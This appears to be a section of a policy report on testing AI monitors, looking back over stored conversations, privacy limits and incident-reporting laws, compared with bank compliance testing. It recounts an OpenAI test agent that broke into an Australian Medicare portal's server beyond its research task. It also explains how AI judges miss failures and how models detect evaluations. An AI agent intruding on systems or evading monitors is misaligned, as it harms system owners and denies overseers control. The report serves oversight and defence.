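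Below-threshold sampling needs a bigger change, because banks concentrate on cases just under the threshold, while an AI judge may give its worst mistakes very low scores. Suppose a judge scores agent runs for signs of failure from 0 to 10, raises an alert at 7 or above, and misses 400 failed runs. In 100 of them the agent mentions a problem, and the judge gives these a 5 or 6. In the other 300 the agent confidently claims success, and the judge gives these a 2 or less. Reviewers who look only at scores of 5 and 6 can find at most a quarter of the missed failures. The company should spread its sample over all scores, even though most low-scoring runs will be fine.

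Seeded tests also carry over, but one success no longer proves much. A judge that flags a given transcript only half the time will often pass a single test, but it has only about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten in a row.

The monitored model may also behave differently during a test. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), found that leading models could often tell a test from real use. Testers can partly avoid this problem by inserting a recorded transcript of real misbehaviour into the monitor's input, because the monitored model then has no part in the test. They would still need to check separately that live transcripts reach the monitor.

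Independent testers matter at least as much for AI as for banks, and their tools have to be independent too. Two teams that never speak can still miss the same failures if both use the same model as a judge. Companies that rent a model may also have little evidence about it beyond the supplier's own safety report. According to Mondaq, bank examiners do not accept a supplier's certificate in place of a bank's own independent work. A company can follow the same rule without seeing the model's weights by sending seeded cases through the finished product.

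The need to act on results doesn't depend on the technology. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found that tools for responsible AI rarely connect a warning from a live system with a person who must answer for it. The two people who screened the full texts often disagreed about which studies qualified (their agreement was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the finding is closer to an informed impression than a measurement. Bank of America's experience suggests that leaving warnings without an accountable person is dangerous even when the tests are good.

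The remedy is different with AI. Bank of America could replace the number 20 with a lower one, but a company with a learned fault may have to choose between withdrawing a model, restricting it and paying people to check its work. Each option upsets somebody, so the choice is easier to make in advance. For example, the company could decide that its agents will lose internet access if the monitor's recall on seeded break-ins falls below 80%, and won't get it back until the recall recovers.

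### A lookback over stored conversations

Lookbacks work for AI. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found a break-in at an Australian government website that nobody had reported. A lookback over customers' conversations is harder than one over these internal runs, because the company may have deleted the conversations.

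Suppose a company replaces the judge that checks its chatbot, and the new version misses one kind of dangerous answer from 1 March to 31 May. The chatbot has 10 million conversations in those 92 days, spread evenly. The company discovers the fault on 15 June and normally deletes conversations after 30 days.

1. It stops the deletion. Only the conversations from 16 May onwards still exist, which is 16 days out of 92, or about 1.74 million conversations. If it waits two weeks to decide, only two days' worth will be left.
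2. It defines a dangerous answer in writing and tests the corrected judge on known examples.
3. It runs the corrected judge on the stored conversations. The judge flags 0.5% of them, or about 8,700.
4. People read the flagged conversations and confirm 435 dangerous answers. At ten minutes each, this takes 1,450 hours.
5. The company warns the affected users, if it still knows who they are.

If the rate was constant, there were about 2,500 detectable cases over the whole period. The company can estimate that it has lost nearly 2,100 of them, but it cannot tell which users they affected. If the corrected judge misses some cases, the true number is higher than this estimate.

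Besides the text of each conversation, the company should keep the model's version and system prompt, any documents and tool results the model received, the judge's version and score, and the decisions of human reviewers. Without the versions, nobody can tell which conversations the faulty judge handled. Asking the chatbot the same questions again can't replace these records, because it may give different answers.

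Keeping flagged conversations longer than the rest doesn't help lookbacks much either. In 2025 Anthropic's published policy was to keep flagged chats for up to two years and to remove other chats within 30 days of users deleting them. This makes sense for investigating abuse, but a lookback is a search for missed cases, which are among the conversations nobody flagged.

### What privacy law allows

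US banks must keep many transaction records for five years, so the data needed for a lookback usually exist. AI companies have no general duty of this kind, and privacy law limits what they may keep. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may keep personal data only for a stated purpose and only as long as that purpose requires, and users can often demand deletion. The regulation sets no fixed time limit, and finding safety faults can be a legitimate purpose, but a company could not easily justify keeping every conversation for years in case a fault turns up. Storing a large number of conversations also creates a privacy risk, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages.

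The conflict led to a court order in May 2025, when a US judge told OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users. Its duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

Keeping a random sample would reduce the problem. Suppose the company keeps 1% of all conversations for a year, removes names and other identifying details, and limits who can read them. It would expect to find 25 of the example's 2,500 cases among the 100,000 stored conversations. If it found 25, the 95% range for the total would be about 1,600 to 3,700, which is narrow enough to judge how serious the failure was. The company still couldn't warn most of the people affected. Removing names also doesn't fully protect users, since the contents of a conversation can identify its author.

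Internal tests usually involve no customers, so they raise far fewer of these difficulties. AI companies therefore have little excuse for deleting their own agents' records within weeks.

### What counts as a case

A bank that runs a lookback can work from a legal definition of a suspicious transaction. The definition in the FinCEN order covers money from crime, as well as any transaction that is out of character for the customer and for which the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. People can disagree about how to apply this definition, but they all work from the same wording.

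AI companies have no equivalent. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, according to CTech. The statement came after Nolan (2026) and others reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The lack of a standard is a problem, but a company can recognize without one that it should report its agents taking over someone else's website.

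The banking definition adapts quite well to agents. A case could be any action that the task did not authorise, or that is unusual for such a task, and for which a reviewer knows of no reasonable explanation. An agent that breaks into a server to answer a question about health spending clearly qualifies. The definition is much less useful for flattery or bad advice, because people disagree about what a good answer is. For those, the company has to write its own standard, have two reviewers judge the same sample separately, and publish how often they disagree. It should do this before the lookback starts, because finding a large number of cases would give it a reason to narrow the definition.

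### Who must monitor, report and audit

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed monitoring rules, but most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a documented plan for collecting and analysing data about the system's performance. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

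These rules are not yet in effect for the systems they target. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers Article 26 directly. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. These two articles will therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

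Many of the monitors in this report would fall outside the high-risk rules even then. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because millions of people use it, and the entry for credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including reporting serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

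California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

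| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Applies from | Proof that the monitoring works? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Users of high-risk systems | Monitor the system, keep logs | December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse performance data | In practice, the same dates | No, only a documented plan |
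| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | In practice, the same dates | No |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Report within 15 days; large developers publish a framework | January 2026 | Not directly |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework, report within 72 hours | January 2027 | Not directly |
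| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Only if the audit tests the monitoring |
| US anti-money-laundering rules | Banks | Independent testing of the compliance programme | In force | Closest to a yes |
| US model-risk guidance | Banks | Manage the risk of errors in models | April 2026 | Not binding |

### A plan is not a test

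None of the AI laws in the table clearly requires a company to show that its monitor would detect a failure. Article 72 comes close, because a provider that collects performance data must document its plan for doing so. But a provider could follow its plan and still collect data that misses the fault. Plans have also become harder to compare across companies because, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes, providers no longer have to use a template from the Commission. This saves work for companies whose systems do not fit a template, but a common template could have included a question about when someone last tested the monitor.

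Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it uses outsiders to assess how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. If monitoring is one of those safeguards, an outsider may test it, but the law largely leaves the extent of that testing to the developer. An Illinois auditor could go further, but an audit that only checks whether the company followed its written procedures would have the same weakness as an annual fire inspection that never mentions the "log only" setting.

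SB 53 treats one kind of monitoring failure as an incident. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A lost data feed, or a judge that gives every transcript the same score, can leave a company just as unable to spot problems, but the rule would not cover either because no model has deceived the developer.

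US banks face the strictest requirement. By law, they must have their compliance programmes independently tested, and a good written plan is not enough. Because this duty applies to the programme as a whole and sets no minimum recall, a weak test can satisfy an examiner for years. The voluntary model-risk guidance does not cover a language model that a bank uses to close alerts, but the duty to test the programme does.

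The reporting deadlines share another weakness. The time limit starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, or in some cases has good reason to believe that one occurred, so it may never start if the company's monitor has silently failed.

### The Medicare portal breach

The breach of a Services Australia website is a good test of these rules because its dates are known. The agency is responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's account of the breach draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

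On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then found a way to run commands on the server behind the Medicare statistics portal, where it read some internal files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

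OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after the search of old runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff there noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 days to report it. It attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a reasonable explanation for a delay of a few days. Services Australia confirmed the weakness within five days, including a weekend, starting from a five-paragraph email.

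The next table applies each reporting period to the breach, on the assumption that OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August.

| Reporting period | Latest date for a report | Would the rule have covered the breach? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 hours (New York) | 15 August | No, the law was not yet in effect |
| 15 days (California) | 27 August | Probably not, since nobody was hurt and no catastrophe was likely |
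| 15 days (EU, Article 73) | 27 August | No, the agent was not a high-risk system on the EU market |
| 30 days (US suspicious activity reports) | 11 September | No, the rule covers financial firms |

OpenAI's email would have met the banks' deadline with a day to spare, if its security team did not know before 12 August. But a suspicious activity report usually describes something a customer has already done, while the weakness in the Medicare portal was still there for anyone else to use. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes Australia's home affairs minister as saying that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about ten hours. If that is right, even a report within 72 hours could come too late to prevent an attack.

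California's definition of a critical safety incident is the more basic problem. It was written for catastrophes and generally requires death, injury or a materially higher risk of mass harm. An incident in which an agent breaks into a foreign government's server and reads some statistics doesn't meet it. Even if it did, the report would have gone to California's emergency services office, which couldn't have repaired the portal. A useful rule for this sort of incident would also require the company to tell the affected system's owner, through a contact channel that someone monitors.

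A shorter deadline would have had a limited effect. Under a 72-hour rule, Services Australia would have heard 26 days earlier, on day 57 instead of day 83. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to report, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. The agency's own security didn't raise the alarm then either.

### Australia's response

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to disclose such behaviour immediately, but this is not yet law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

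The proposal's scope suits this case much better than California's. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, which asks the government to consider time-limited reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The Medicare breach was both, and neither term requires an injury. But "misaligned behaviour" could include every instance of an agent ignoring an instruction. If a company sent the regulator thousands of trivial reports a week, the serious ones would wait in a queue, as alerts do at banks. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring prompt reports only when an agent enters a system without permission or interferes with its own monitoring, and regular summaries of all other incidents.

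Reporting rules, like penalties at banks, can discourage companies from looking for failures. A rival of OpenAI that never searched its old runs would have had nothing to disclose. The fourth recommendation would address this by protecting companies that report promptly. The protection would be modelled on existing Australian limits on how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. It would make searching less risky for companies but wouldn't require them to search.

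The eighth recommendation might give companies a reason to test their monitors before anything goes wrong. It asks officials to consider a criminal offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent. A court would then have to decide what monitoring was reasonable, much as a court asks which precautions a careful tug owner would have taken. The offence would be a crude measure, though, and it is uncertain whether it would have applied here. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any existing law, and the police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

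The planned Australian regulator could ask for direct proof that monitors work without waiting for a court. The government is considering a requirement that companies allow independent evaluation of their models, and an evaluator could test the monitors at the same time. OpenAI already has a confirmed case to test with, the transcript of the Medicare breach. An evaluator could run several versions of it with changed details through the live monitor, and measure how many the monitor flags and how long a person takes to respond.
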